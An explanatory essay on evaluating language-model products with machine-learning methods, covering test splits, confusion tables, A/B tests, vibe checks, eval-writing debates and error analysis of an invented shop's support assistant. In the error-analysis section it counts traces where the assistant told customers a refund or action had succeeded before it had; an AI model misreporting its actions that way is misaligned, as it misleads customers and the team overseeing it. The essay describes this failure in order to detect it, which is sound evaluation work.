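# Evaluating Products Built on Language Models with Methods from Machine Learning

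## What machine learning teams already did, and what language models changed

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A handful of companies train the strongest models and rent them out through an API, which lets another company's software send text and get text back. A product team combines the rented model with written instructions (the prompt), a search over company documents (retrieval), connections to other systems (tools) and ordinary code. Evaluating the product means running repeatable tests of how often the whole system does what it should.

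Most of the methods for evaluating these products come from machine learning, the older field in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a checklist of 28 tests from Google, explains that such systems need more testing than ordinary software because their behaviour depends on data and on models that nobody can fully specify in advance. Products that contain a language model have the same problem and some additional ones.

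### A spam filter, from data to users

Suppose a team building a spam filter has 10,000 emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. The team splits them at random into three sets. The model learns from 8,000 emails, the training set. The team compares versions of the filter on another 1,000, the development set, which many textbooks call the validation set. It doesn't use the last 1,000, the test set, until it thinks the filter is finished.

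Teams keep test data separate from training data because models can overfit. A model can do well on its training emails by learning coincidences, such as a typo that appeared in four spam messages, that don't help it classify new mail. A high score on the training set is therefore weak evidence that the model works, and teams get much better evidence by testing it on emails that truly played no part in training. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson in the company's machine learning course, describes a spam model with 99% precision on both its training and its test data. The test result was inflated because nobody had removed duplicates before the split, so copies of the same spam emails were in both sets. Information can also leak when training and test data cover the same period. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a list of 43 rules from practice at Google, advises that if the training data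 ends on January 5th, the test data should start on January 6th, since that is closer to how the model will be used.

Development data loses its value in a subtler way. Suppose the team tries twenty versions, all of which would be right on 96% of emails in the long run. On 1,000 emails, luck alone typically moves a score by about 0.6 percentage points either way (one standard error). If the versions' errors are independent, the luckiest of the twenty will score about 97.2%, and the team will mistake that luck for an improvement. An untouched test set can reveal the mistake, but only a few times, because whenever the team bases a decision on a test score, it is using the test set as a development set. Both sets "wear out", as Google's course puts it, and the team then needs fresh data.

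The team also needs something to beat. Zinkevich recommends trying simple rules before any learning, and for spam the obvious one is to block senders who have sent spam before. That rule is the baseline. On the test set, where 100 emails are spam and 900 are legitimate, it blocks 45 of the spam emails and, by mistake, 9 legitimate ones. The trained filter does this:

| | Filter blocks it | Filter lets it through | Total |
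|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Legitimate | 18 (false positives) | 882 (true negatives) | 900 |

"Positive" here means spam, which is what the filter detects. Tests of a language model product are meant to detect failures, so there "positive" will mean that a failure is present.

This confusion table gives four rates. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of spam that the filter catches (80/100, or 80%). The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of legitimate mail that it lets through (882/900, or 98%). Precision is the share of blocked emails that were spam (80/98, or about 82%). Accuracy is the share of all emails that the filter handles correctly (962/1,000, or 96.2%).

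Accuracy is the measure people usually choose, but it is the least useful one here, because a filter that lets everything through would score 90%. Google gives a more extreme example, in which 1% of the mail is spam and a filter that does nothing is 99% accurate. Precision depends on how much of the mail is spam. If the example filter runs on mail that is only 1% spam, then out of 1,000 emails it catches 8 of the 10 spam messages and blocks about 20 of the 990 legitimate ones. Its precision falls to about 29%, although its TPR and TNR stay the same. Any of these rates can also hide a serious failure in one part of the data. Breck and colleagues describe a model whose accuracy rises by 1% overall but drops by 50% in one country, so they recommend a separate score for each important slice of the data.

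The filter raises TPR from the baseline's 45% to 80%, with almost the same precision (83% before, 82% after). But it also blocks twice as many legitimate emails, 18 instead of 9. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how much users mind losing a real email, which the labels don't record.

Everything up to this point is offline evaluation, which means testing on stored or generated inputs before users see a change. Online evaluation measures the change on real users, usually with an A/B test, in which software randomly assigns users to the old or new version and the team compares the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except the version, so the team can attribute any difference larger than chance to the version. Suppose 10,000 users get the baseline and 10,000 get the new filter. Over a month, 100 people in the baseline group switch filtering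 off altogether, and 160 do so in the other group. That gap is nearly four standard errors, so the team can conclude that the new filter is causing more people to switch filtering off, even though it did better offline.

Experienced teams do not expect every gain in offline scores to improve the product. Microsoft's Bing team reported that fewer than a third of ideas tested in controlled experiments improve the metric they were meant to improve, and that the share at Bing was lower still. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), by Bernardi and colleagues, covers around 150 customer-facing models at Booking.com, and one of its lessons is that model performance and business performance are different things. An interview study with 18 machine learning engineers is titled *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) for the same reason. Breck and colleagues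 suggest checking whether offline scores track online results by running a small A/B test with a deliberately worsened model and seeing whether the online numbers fall too.

Before language models became widespread, working teams had already departed somewhat from textbook practice. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine learning engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, and many of them regularly added failures from live use to their validation data. At one company, three people met every week to review a queue of failed predictions, and analysts then collected more data like them. Learning from failures is harder with spam filters, because users never see the blocked mail and so can't correct mistakes about it. Zinkevich's solution is to deliver a random 1% of traffic unfiltered. This gives the team clean data, and a filter that blocks 75% of spam still blocks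 about 74%.

An engineer whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed was already working on a customer support chatbot. Its language model suggested replies that included opening hours, though it had no access to that information. The team wrote a filter that threw out any suggested reply with a time in it, rather than trying to retrain the model.

### Old work under new names

For years, a company that wanted a chatbot or a spam filter needed people who could gather data and train a model, but APIs removed that need. Latent Space's *The Rise of the AI Engineer*, an essay from 2023, described tasks that had taken a research team five years in 2013 and now took only API documentation and a spare afternoon. It called the new order of work "fire, ready, aim", in which builders prompt a model, see whether the product idea works, and collect data afterwards. Huyen, in *The AI Engineering Stack*, an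 excerpt from a 2025 book, agrees that builders no longer have to know machine learning, though it still helps when a model doesn't work as expected.

People in a range of jobs now evaluate these products. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who develop products on language models, most of them through APIs. Three were data scientists, and the rest were six research professionals, four designers, four software engineers and two people from marketing. The researchers chose the sample for variety, so it doesn't show how common each role is, but marketing staff would have been unusual on the spam-filter team.

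Husain (2026), in *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, the written version of a conference talk, argues that APIs let teams ship language model products without data scientists, but did not remove the work data scientists did. Most of that work, in Husain's account, was setting up experiments to see how a system does on unseen data, debugging systems that behave partly at random, and designing good metrics, rather than training models. A team that calls someone else's model still has to do all of this, but Husain complains that many teams don't. They put up a dashboard of off-the-shelf scores for helpfulness and coherence, or ask a model whether the output was good, and never look at the data.

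He offers such teams something like a dictionary, under the motto "The names changed, the work did not." In it, a trace is the full record of one session with the product: user messages, model outputs, retrieved documents and tool calls. An LLM judge is a language model that grades outputs. The right-hand column below adds what each activity would have been on the spam-filter team.

| What the product team does | Husain's older name for it | On the spam-filter team |
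|---|---|---|
| Reads traces and sorts the failures into types | Exploratory data analysis | Reads misfiled emails and looks for patterns |
| Checks an LLM judge against human labels | Model evaluation | Fills in the confusion table |
| Builds representative test sets from production data | Experimental design | Decides which emails belong in the test set |
| Gets domain experts to label outputs | Data collection | Gets people to mark emails as spam or legitimate |
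| Monitors whether the product works in use | Production ML | Watches complaints and blocking rates after launch |

Some rows match only loosely. To a statistician, experimental design is largely about who gets which treatment, and choosing examples for a test set is closer to sampling. The row on judges matches almost exactly. A judge that takes an output and returns "pass" or "fail" is a classifier, just as the spam filter is, so the whole confusion table applies to it. The warning about accuracy also applies, because if the product fails 5% of the time, a judge that passes everything is 95% accurate.

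Others make much the same case. Eugene Yan writes in *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* that machine learning teams have been building against validation and test sets for decades, and that only the names are different. Huyen lists systematic experimentation and feedback from production data among the things that haven't changed. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Yan and Husain have written together and share much of the same experience. None of them offers a survey or an experiment showing that teams that adopt the older practices build better products.

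Machine learning teams also followed good practices less consistently than people suggest when they talk of a revival or, like Husain, call verifying classifiers a lost art. Breck and colleagues asked several dozen teams at Google about 28 tests and found that no test was in use at more than 80% of the teams. An engineer told Shankar and colleagues that teammates each kept a private, slightly different copy of the evaluation notebook.

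### What does not carry over

A hypothetical support assistant for an online shop chats with customers and can look up orders, issue refunds and cancel purchases. It consists of a rented model, a prompt, a search over the shop's policy documents, and tools that connect it to the order system.

The shop's team trained nothing, so it has no set of 10,000 labelled examples to split. The spam filter's test score was meaningful because the test emails came from the same source as the training emails and, with luck, as the next month's mail. The shop doesn't know what text the model learned from, and before launch it may have no conversations between customers and the assistant. It has to gather or invent its test inputs, and the score is useful only to the extent that those inputs resemble what customers will type. Yan, Bischof and colleagues (2024), in *What We Learned from a Year of Building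 with LLMs (Part II)*, treat this mismatch between development and production data as the successor to an old machine learning problem, the mismatch between training data and live data. Even spelling can create a mismatch, because customers make typos and the test messages a team writes for itself often have none.

Teams can still overfit, but now they overfit the prompt instead of the model. A team that rewrites its prompt forty times against the same fifty conversations is fitting the prompt to those fifty, so it still needs to test the prompt on conversations it didn't use for the rewrites.

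Fewer tasks also have a single right answer. An email is either spam or not, but a customer who wants to return opened headphones might get a short refusal with a link to the policy, a longer one with an apology, an offer of store credit, or a question about whether the headphones are faulty, and all four could be fine. Huyen points out that nobody can write down every acceptable chatbot response in advance, so a reply that differs from the stored one may still be right. Expert teams have this problem too. Van der Maden and colleagues recount that the team behind Google's NotebookLM wanted to know whether its AI-generated podcasts were entertaining, and found both yes/no ratings and rating scales inadequate. The confusion table still works, but only after somebody has decided what counts as a failure and has read the outputs with that in mind. Reviewers can say definitely whether the assistant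 refunded an order outside the returns window, but often not whether its reply was good.

Training a machine learning model could produce different results from one run to the next, as Breck and colleagues noted, but a trained model such as a spam filter normally gives the same email the same score every time. An assistant built on a language model may word its reply to the same request differently each time, and occasionally take a different action. If it mishandles a particular request one time in ten, a single test run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Five runs have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of revealing at least one failure, and twenty runs have about an 88% chance. Yan and colleagues therefore recommend running every test input several times and looking at all the outputs.

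Finding the cause of a failure is harder as well. Suppose the assistant quotes a 30-day returns window when the policy allows 14. The search may have fetched last year's policy, the prompt may contradict the document, or the model may have received the right text and still got it wrong. Van der Maden and colleagues found practitioners stuck with evaluation results they couldn't turn into improvements, because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the retrieval or the model was at fault. They call this the results-actionability gap. It isn't wholly new, since machine learning engineers already knew that components get entangled and that improving one can make another worse. A trace helps with part of the problem, because if it shows that the wrong policy document was retrieved, the search is the place to start.

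Finally, the language model at the center of the product belongs to somebody else. The spam filter changes when its owners retrain it, whereas a supplier can update or withdraw a rented model on its own schedule. Yan and colleagues reported that when Voiceflow, a maker of chatbot software, moved from one version of GPT-3.5 to a later one, its performance dropped 10% on a task of classifying what users wanted. GoDaddy's results improved with the same later version. Voiceflow knew it was switching, so its case is evidence that a prompt can suit one version and not the next, but it is little evidence about unannounced changes. A team can guard against unannounced changes by pinning the model, which means requesting one fixed version by name. When the supplier retires that version, the team has to test everything again on the replacement.

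### Benchmarks and product evals

Suppliers usually release a model with its scores on benchmarks, which are shared, public tests for comparing general-purpose models. For instance, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and Terminal-Bench consists of complex command-line tasks. A product eval, by contrast, is a repeatable test of one behaviour of a complete product, including its model, prompts, retrieval, tools and code.

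In *AI Evals*, a set of answers to their students' questions, Husain and Shankar explain the difference using an agent that cancels orders. The agent is similar to the invented support assistant. Its product evals might check that it selected the correct order and that it waited for the cancellation tool to succeed before telling the customer the order was cancelled. A high score on GPQA Diamond gives a team little information about either, because the benchmark doesn't involve the shop's systems.

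Benchmarks are useful for drawing up a shortlist of models, but even then a score reflects how the tester used the model as well as the model itself. Huyen reports that when Google launched Gemini in December 2023, it announced that Gemini had beaten ChatGPT on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A change of prompting technique had raised Gemini Ultra's score from 83.7% to 90.04%, and under the simpler technique ChatGPT scored higher. The shop's assistant will run with a prompt, documents and customers that appear in no benchmark, so two models may well rank differently there than on a public leaderboard.

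Husain and Shankar point out that most products need several evals of their own, because a product can fail in different ways. For example, an assistant that picks the right order every time can still refuse a refund the customer is owed.

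## Building a prototype and deciding when to start measuring

A team rarely has any evals when it begins, because it first wants to know whether the idea works. At the invented shop, an engineer pastes the returns policy into a prompt, connects it to a rented model and has an assistant answering questions the same afternoon. The engineer tries a dozen requests, reads the replies and rewrites the prompt to fix any that look wrong. After a few rounds of this, the engineer shows colleagues a demo, which usually goes well.

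A successful demo is weak evidence that an assistant is reliable. Even if the assistant mishandles one request in ten, a demo with five requests will go perfectly more often than not, especially if the engineer picks requests that worked before. With 2,000 conversations a day, the same assistant would fail 200 customers. Small error rates also add up within a single task. If a refund takes five steps, from finding the order to confirming the payment, and the assistant independently gets each step right 98% of the time, it will complete only about 90% of refunds correctly.

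### From demo to dependable product

LinkedIn's engineers described this distance in 2024, after building a feature on language models. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn shares insights into the challenges of putting LLMs to work*, 80% of the product worked within the first month, and the team then needed four more months to reach 95%. Its goal was more than 99%, which meant cutting the remaining shortfall by more than four fifths. CIO Dive describes the 80% as a share of the team's target for the experience, so the figures are best read as rough measures of progress. Bottaro, who worked at LinkedIn, told CIO Dive that the evaluation criteria kept growing because quality was so hard to write down.

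Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal, made the same complaint in April 2024, in a remark republished by Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models. Marlinspike said he could build 90% of a solution very fast, but found the last 10% harder to finish than in ordinary engineering because the product had a black box at its center.

Models have improved a lot since then, and prototypes have become even quicker to build. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic estimated that the time from having an idea to building it had fallen from between six and twelve months to maybe a week. Yet her team, which makes the software-writing agent Claude Code, took more than six months to trust its automated code reviewer to check some changes without a human. At first, people reviewed everything. The team then stopped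 requiring human review only for files where the automated reviewer was catching every problem, and whenever a change caused an incident, the team added that change to the reviewer's eval set. People still review changes to the core of the product. In both this case and LinkedIn's, getting something to work took less time than the work that followed, although code review is a different job from LinkedIn's feature and the two timelines aren't strictly comparable.

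### Prompt, try, revise, show

Most builders run the prototyping loop by feel. They test by trying some inputs and judging the outputs informally, which they call a vibe check. This can still be done carefully. One practitioner whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed tried prompts by hand to learn what to look for, then generated a larger batch of responses under different prompts and settings and gave them to users in a spreadsheet to rate. Another, who was building a creative writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for several characters, read the lines aloud to hear whether they sounded like a real person, and gave each a mark. A third showed colleagues a flawed prototype so that they would see the errors and start thinking about safeguards.

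Builders need to show the prototype to users early because users and builders notice different things. One interviewee described sessions in which people thought aloud while using the product. When the model did something only roughly related to a request, the technical staff called it a bug, but the user was delighted. Another team had a young Black woman try its chatbot, and she found it patronizing, which nobody on the team had noticed.

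Sometimes the people who build a product also use it. In the Latent Space podcast episode *Claude Code*, Boris Cherny recalls that the product began as a quick experiment that reacted to whatever music Cherny was playing. It became useful once Cherny let it run commands and write code. The core team began using it every day, and then Anthropic's engineers and researchers did too. The team decided to release it after seeing the chart of daily users rise almost vertically.

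### How teams evaluate in practice

Van der Maden and colleagues studied what happens after this stage. They recruited their 19 practitioners through professional networks, social media and industry conferences, and interviewed each one over Zoom for 45 to 60 minutes between February and May 2025. The practitioners' employers ranged from companies with fewer than five people to those with more than 500. Two researchers separately labelled the themes in three interviews, compared results and agreed on a shared list of codes, which the team revised as the work went on. They identified ten practices.

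| Kind of work | Practice | Practitioners (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the product | Vibe checks | 12 |
| | Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| | Working with experts in the subject | 15 |
| | Automated tests | 13 |
| Designing the tests | Turning vague ideas of quality into criteria | 14 |
| | Choosing metrics that people can act on or explain | 14 |
| | Making improvised tests reusable | 11 |
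| Organizing the work | Agreeing on what to evaluate | 13 |
| | Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |
| | Arguing for time and money for evaluation | 10 |

These are counts of interviewees who described a practice, so they don't show how common it is in the industry. The researchers also acknowledge that they recorded what people say they do rather than watching them work, and that their recruiting probably favoured people who already cared about evaluation.

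Even in this group, only three people could explain at all clearly what they do in a vibe check. Several teams used public leaderboards to pick a model, but nobody ran a full benchmark suite on the finished product, and only three people used an LLM judge. Office politics influenced the choice of some metrics. One team chose groundedness, which measures whether the retrieved documents support the answer, because product managers objected to it least. One practitioner chose the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, because colleagues could follow a single number even if they didn't know what it meant.

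An earlier study looked at a company with far more money and shared tools. In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people on product teams at Microsoft, then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees. They surveyed that many because nobody had a list of who worked on language models. Fewer than 3% replied (332 people), and only 182 of them went on to the part about language models. In that part, 76.6% reported manual effort in evaluation, 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc, and 36.3% reported a lack of proper or consistent evaluation. With so few replies, these figures are only a rough guide even to Microsoft.

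Van der Maden and colleagues misreport two of these figures. They write that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, but that was the share of respondents who reported manual effort. They also write that only 36.3% have proper evaluation, which reverses the finding.

The Microsoft teams were more willing to automate. Nine of the twelve product teams used LLM judges somewhere, although many respondents found the judges unreliable. The teams also had trouble with basic questions. One interviewee said the hardest thing was agreeing on what counts as a bug. Another kept having to explain to engineers that an eval set differs from unit tests, the small automatic checks that ordinary code has to pass every time. On an eval set, 63 failures could be acceptable, because the team learned the system's limits from them.

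### Why a low score doesn't locate the fault

In van der Maden's interviews, 17 of the 19 practitioners had trouble acting on their results. This difficulty, the results-actionability gap, came up more often than any other. One practitioner asked the developers what they would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, and their only plan was to watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad enough score would lead them to withdraw the product.

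A small calculation shows why they were stuck. Suppose the invented assistant answers 70% of policy questions correctly, and a correct answer requires the search to find the right document and the model to read it properly. The search might find the right document 80% of the time, and the model might read it properly 87.5% of those times (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.70). Or the search might succeed 95% of the time and the model about 74%. The team should start with the search in the first case and with the prompt or the model in the second, but the score is 70% in both, so the team can tell them apart only by checking the search results separately.

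Real products have more than two parts, and the parts affect each other. A team can change the wording of the prompt, the number of documents retrieved, the model or its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. In the Microsoft survey, 52.0% of respondents said a complex prompt had too many variables to test with confidence. User comments can be just as hard to trace to a cause. The team with the patronizing chatbot knew it had a real problem, but didn't know whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation.

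Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the date, the effect and whether the team kept the change. They also suggest that before building each component, a team should write down its most likely failure, how the team would detect it and what it could adjust. One interviewee derived every test from a list of things that must never happen, so that a failed test pointed to a specific requirement. The researchers drew these suggestions from interviews and earlier work, but didn't test whether following them helps. Changing one thing at a time can also miss improvements that need two changes at once. For instance, improving search won't help much if the prompt still contains last year's returns policy.

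### Whether to outgrow vibe checks

Nahar and colleagues treat manual testing mostly as a burden that better methods should reduce. Van der Maden and colleagues think testing by feel is a sensible response to products whose outputs have no single right answer, and that researchers should help people do it better instead of trying to replace it. They say their backgrounds influenced this interpretation, as several of them study how people use computers. Their interviewees were divided. One called vibe checks "irreplaceable", another called the team's own methods "not at all scientific", and eleven were trying to make their tests more systematic.

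*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that vibe checks pick up something real. The researchers surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical. Of these, 82% had tested models informally on their own prompts, and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from its benchmark scores. The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums and video reviews. They concluded that people who vibe-test adapt both their inputs and their criteria to their own needs.

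Itzhak and colleagues then imitated this process automatically. They rewrote coding problems to suit four imaginary users, from a beginner to an advanced programmer, and had LLM judges compare the models' answers from each user's point of view. When they compared GPT-5.1 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, one model's win rate for the beginner was 3% on the original problems, 6% when the problems were reworded without personalizing them, and 77% on the personalized ones. The users were simulated and the judges were models, so this doesn't prove that real beginners would change their minds. Still, it suggests that a vibe check that is right for the person doing it can be wrong for somebody else, which is a problem for a team whose customers are very different from its engineers.

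Anthropic says Claude Code has evals, although people who doubt that products need them at all often cite it as an example. *Are evals dead?*, from LangWatch, which sells evaluation software, records the claim that Claude Code and many other coding agents have none. Anthropic writes that the team began by iterating quickly on feedback from employees and outside users, then added evals, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits. By July 2026, Wu was describing a set of external evals and a larger internal set, along with newer ones for habits that annoy users, such as telling them to go to sleep.

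Anthropic still relies heavily on daily use to decide which features to release. Employees get each feature first, and the public gets it only if enough employees start using it and keep using it. This works because many employees are programmers who use a programming tool all day and can often tell quickly whether its code is good. The invented shop's engineers can't rely on their own use as much, because they don't regularly return headphones.

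Raindrop's *Thoughts on Evals* makes a different case against relying on evals. Raindrop sells software that monitors products in use, and admits that this gives it an incentive to argue this way. It points out that teams tend to build eval sets from failures they have already found, so the sets can't reveal the ones they haven't. It suggests keeping about 100 cases to check that what worked before still works, then releasing each change to a small share of users and watching what happens. But Raindrop uses evals itself, and writes that it needs them to change its own product without breaking it.

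The vendors on the other side don't dismiss vibe checks either. Ankur Goyal, chief executive of the evaluation company Braintrust, told Aakash in *Evals are the new PRD* that vibe checks are a form of eval, though one that doesn't scale. A blogger called Steve thinks the backlash is really against eval suites that nobody can interpret, where a score rises from 0.71 to 0.74 but the team would have acted the same way if it had fallen. Husain and Shankar expect the need for evals to remain even if models become perfect, because a team would still have to check that the model is solving the right problem.

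So almost everyone in this dispute accepts some informal testing and some written tests, and disagrees mainly about the proportions. Vibe checks are good at finding problems nobody had thought of, but bad at comparing versions. Suppose a new prompt halves the assistant's failure rate from 20% to 10%, and the engineer reads ten fresh outputs from each version. About 38% of the time, the new prompt will show at least as many failures as the old one.

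According to Anthropic, teams without evals run into trouble after early prototyping, once the product is in use and growing. Users report that it feels worse after a change, and the team can only guess whether it is. Writing evals reduces this guessing but doesn't eliminate it. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Willison (2025) called a robust approach to evals the most important thing separating reliable AI systems from those whose developers just hope they work. A year later, he told the Claude Code team that he still didn't have a great feel for testing whether a prompt change had improved his product, and Wu replied that the team doesn't have complete confidence about that either.

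### Evals first or failures first

A team can write its tests before it builds a feature or after it has seen the feature fail. In *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, Yan recommends writing them first. This is called eval-driven development, after test-driven development, in which programmers write a test and then the code that passes it. The team defines success, measures a simple prompt as a baseline, and reruns the evals after each change to the prompt or the retrieval, so it knows from the first day whether it is making progress.

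In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar generally advise against writing tests in advance. They argue that language models can fail in endless ways, so the team will spend its time on failures it imagined. The team will also have the wrong idea of success, because people revise their standards as they read outputs, which is known as criteria drift. In their example, a support agent correctly passes refund requests to a human, as company policy requires, so its conversations would pass a test written beforehand. The team might realize how frustrating the process is for customers only after reading a few of those conversations.

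Husain and Shankar allow an exception for rules where the team knows exactly what success looks like, such as never mentioning competitors. Yan also tells teams to begin by looking at data and labelling failures, and labelling data is the first step in his *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*. The two sides still disagree because they make different assumptions. Yan's advice assumes the team can describe success before it sees the feature work, as machine learning teams with labelled data usually could. Husain and Shankar assume the team can look at plenty of outputs first, and that the failures it finds that way won't do much harm.

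The effort a check requires also matters. A check in ordinary code takes little work to write, so the team loses little if it never catches anything. Husain and Shankar estimate that an LLM judge needs more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance, which is a lot of work for a failure that may never happen.

At the invented shop, the team can write the rule "never refund more than the customer paid" and check it in code before the assistant issues its first refund. Waiting for a failure would be reckless. But nobody at the shop can define well what makes a refusal kind until they have read some, so the team should build a prototype, read what it writes, and then decide whether unkind refusals are common enough to deserve a test.

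Husain and Shankar recommend that one expert who understands the users and has the final say on quality spend at least 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change. A notebook is enough for this. Reading 50 outputs in 30 minutes allows 36 seconds for each, so long conversations will take more time. At the shop, the reader should be someone who has handled returns, rather than the engineer who wrote the prompt. The team can later use the reader's notes in an error analysis, sorting the failures into types and counting them.

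If a failure affects 5% of outputs, a random sample of twenty has a 64% chance of including at least one example, and a sample of fifty has a 92% chance. A failure that affects 1% will appear in a sample of fifty only about 40% of the time. The shop therefore can't count on the person reading outputs to catch a rare but expensive mistake, such as refunding the same order twice, and needs a check in code for it from the start.

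## Reading outputs and sorting the failures

After reading fifty outputs, a team usually has a page of scattered notes, such as "curt reply" or "quoted the wrong returns window." Error analysis turns these notes into a ranked list of problems. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, consider it the most important activity in evaluation because it helps a team decide which evals to write. In *AI Evals*, they report spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects. Error analysis also helps with the results-actionability gap, since a team can act more easily on "the assistant announced a refund that hadn't gone through" than on a groundedness score of 0.5.

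### From traces to counts

The team starts by gathering about 100 varied traces. At the invented shop, these cover refunds, cancellations and policy questions, in long and short conversations. If the assistant passes a customer to a human, the trace should continue until the customer's problem is solved or the session ends, because many failures happen at the handoff. For example, the assistant may hand over too late or without telling the human what the customer has already explained.

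A reader then goes through the traces and writes free-form notes, without preset categories or scores. It's easiest to read what the customer saw, decide whether they got what they needed, and then look at the tool calls. A note might be "Asked twice for a person, got a link to the FAQ." Husain and Shankar suggest that beginners note only the first failure in each trace, because early mistakes often cause later ones. For example, a search that fetches the wrong policy can lead to a wrong answer and an angry customer.

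The notes should include problems that aren't the model's fault. In one of Husain and Shankar's examples, a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, because nobody built a way to fetch one. The reader shouldn't try to work out causes yet, since that takes time and matters only for the failures the team decides to fix.

Next, the team groups similar notes into failure modes. For example, "Asked twice for a person" and "fraud complaint, no human offered" are both missed handoffs. Each group should be narrow enough that its failures might share a fix. "Login issues" is too broad, because crashing after login and taking too long to log in need different fixes. The team counts the traces in each group and keeps reading until new traces no longer reveal new failure modes or change the existing ones. Husain and Shankar recommend reviewing at least 100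 traces.

Noting only the first failure in each conversation makes reading faster, but it undercounts later failures. A conversation with a wrong policy answer and then a rude reply counts only as a wrong answer, so rudeness looks rarer than it is. People also disagree about where a failure began. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software backgrounds practised together and then independently marked the earliest step worth correcting in failed runs of multi-agent systems. All three chose the same step 74% of the time, and at least two agreed 96% of the time.

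### Methods from sociology

This procedure comes from grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss developed while studying dying hospital patients and published in 1967. They wanted to build theories from data instead of collecting data to test a hypothesis. In open coding, a researcher labels passages of an interview or field notes with short descriptions. In axial coding, which Strauss and Juliet Corbin described in 1990, the researcher connects the resulting categories to one another and to their conditions and consequences. Product teams use the term "axial coding" more loosely, mostly for grouping their notes, and leave causes for later.

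The stopping rule is called saturation, and researchers don't agree on what it means. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes four versions. For Glaser and Strauss, a category was saturated when more data no longer helped to develop it, and researchers had to deliberately look for varied cases before deciding that. Many later researchers stop when no new codes appear, which is closer to what product teams do. Saunders and colleagues point out that any decision to stop is a prediction about data nobody has looked at.

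That prediction can easily be wrong about rare failures. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), the researcher coding the traces stopped after two consecutive batches of 50 produced no new codes. That is a stricter rule than most teams follow, but a failure that affects 1% of traces still has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 random traces.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how quickly categories appear. They sorted 3,211 runs in which several models debated a question and got it wrong, then checked how many of the categories they would have found with smaller samples. Fifty runs were enough to find every broad category but only 81% of the narrow ones. With 200 runs they would have found 92% of the narrow categories, and with 2,000 runs, 99%. These runs were all failures, so a team whose product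 fails in 38 of 100 traces would need to read about 130 traces to see fifty failures. A support assistant will have different categories, which may appear faster or slower, but a first round of reading is likely to find the main kinds of failure and miss some of the specific ones.

### The shop's first hundred traces

At the invented shop, the person reading the traces has handled returns for years and finds that 38 of the first 100 fail. The team then guesses how many repeat contacts and how much lost goodwill and money each kind of failure leads to.

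| Failure mode | Traces | Guessed cost of each | Total | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed handoff to a human | 14 | $4 | $56 | Builds an eval, because the prompt already contains the rule |
| Wrong policy answer | 9 | $10 | $90 | Removes last year's policy from the search, then counts again |
| Said an action had succeeded before it had | 7 | $25 | $175 | Adds a check in code |
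| Poor tone | 5 | $1 | $5 | Describes the right tone in the prompt |
| Other | 3 | – | – | Keeps the notes |

Missed handoffs are the most common failure, but false claims of success come first once the team considers cost. A customer who believes a refund has gone through may not check for weeks. The costs are guesses, but false claims stay at the top as long as each one costs more than about $13. The gap between 14 missed handoffs and 9 wrong policy answers is only about one standard error, so another hundred traces could easily reverse their order.

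Multiplying counts by costs also gives no weight to failures that didn't appear in the sample, so the shop keeps its check for double refunds whatever the table shows.

Some rows need only a fix, not an eval. Husain and Shankar find that many teams are disappointed by outputs that don't match preferences the teams never put in the prompt, such as short replies. The shop's prompt doesn't mention tone, so the team adds two sentences about it and reads some new conversations to see whether they helped. Removing the old policy document is also a bug fix. Missed handoffs do need an eval, because the prompt already includes instructions for when to call a human and the assistant sometimes doesn't follow them. The team will probably have to try several fixes and measure each one. Deciding whether a conversation needed a human takes judgment, so an LLM judge could be worth building here. Code can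 check for false claims of success by comparing the time of the tool's confirmation with the time of the message to the customer.

### Choosing which traces to read

A shop with 2,000 conversations a day can read only a small fraction of them. *AI Evals* compares five ways of choosing which ones to read, and each misses something.

| Method | What the shop would read | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
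| Random sampling | Any conversation, with equal probability | Rare failures, if the batch is small |
| Clustering | A few conversations from each group of similar ones | Differences the grouping ignores, such as tone when software groups by topic |
| Extreme values | The slowest or longest conversations, or those with the most tool calls | Failures in conversations of ordinary length and speed |
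| Classifier flags | Conversations that an existing eval or model marks as suspicious | Kinds of failure the classifier doesn't know about |
| User complaints | Conversations that customers rated badly | Problems customers don't notice or don't report |

*MAESTRO* (2026) tested multi-agent systems and found that about 75% of failures raised no error. The systems finished normally and produced plausible but unusable answers, so the failures became apparent only when someone inspected the output. A team that read only the runs that crashed or timed out would have missed most of the failures.

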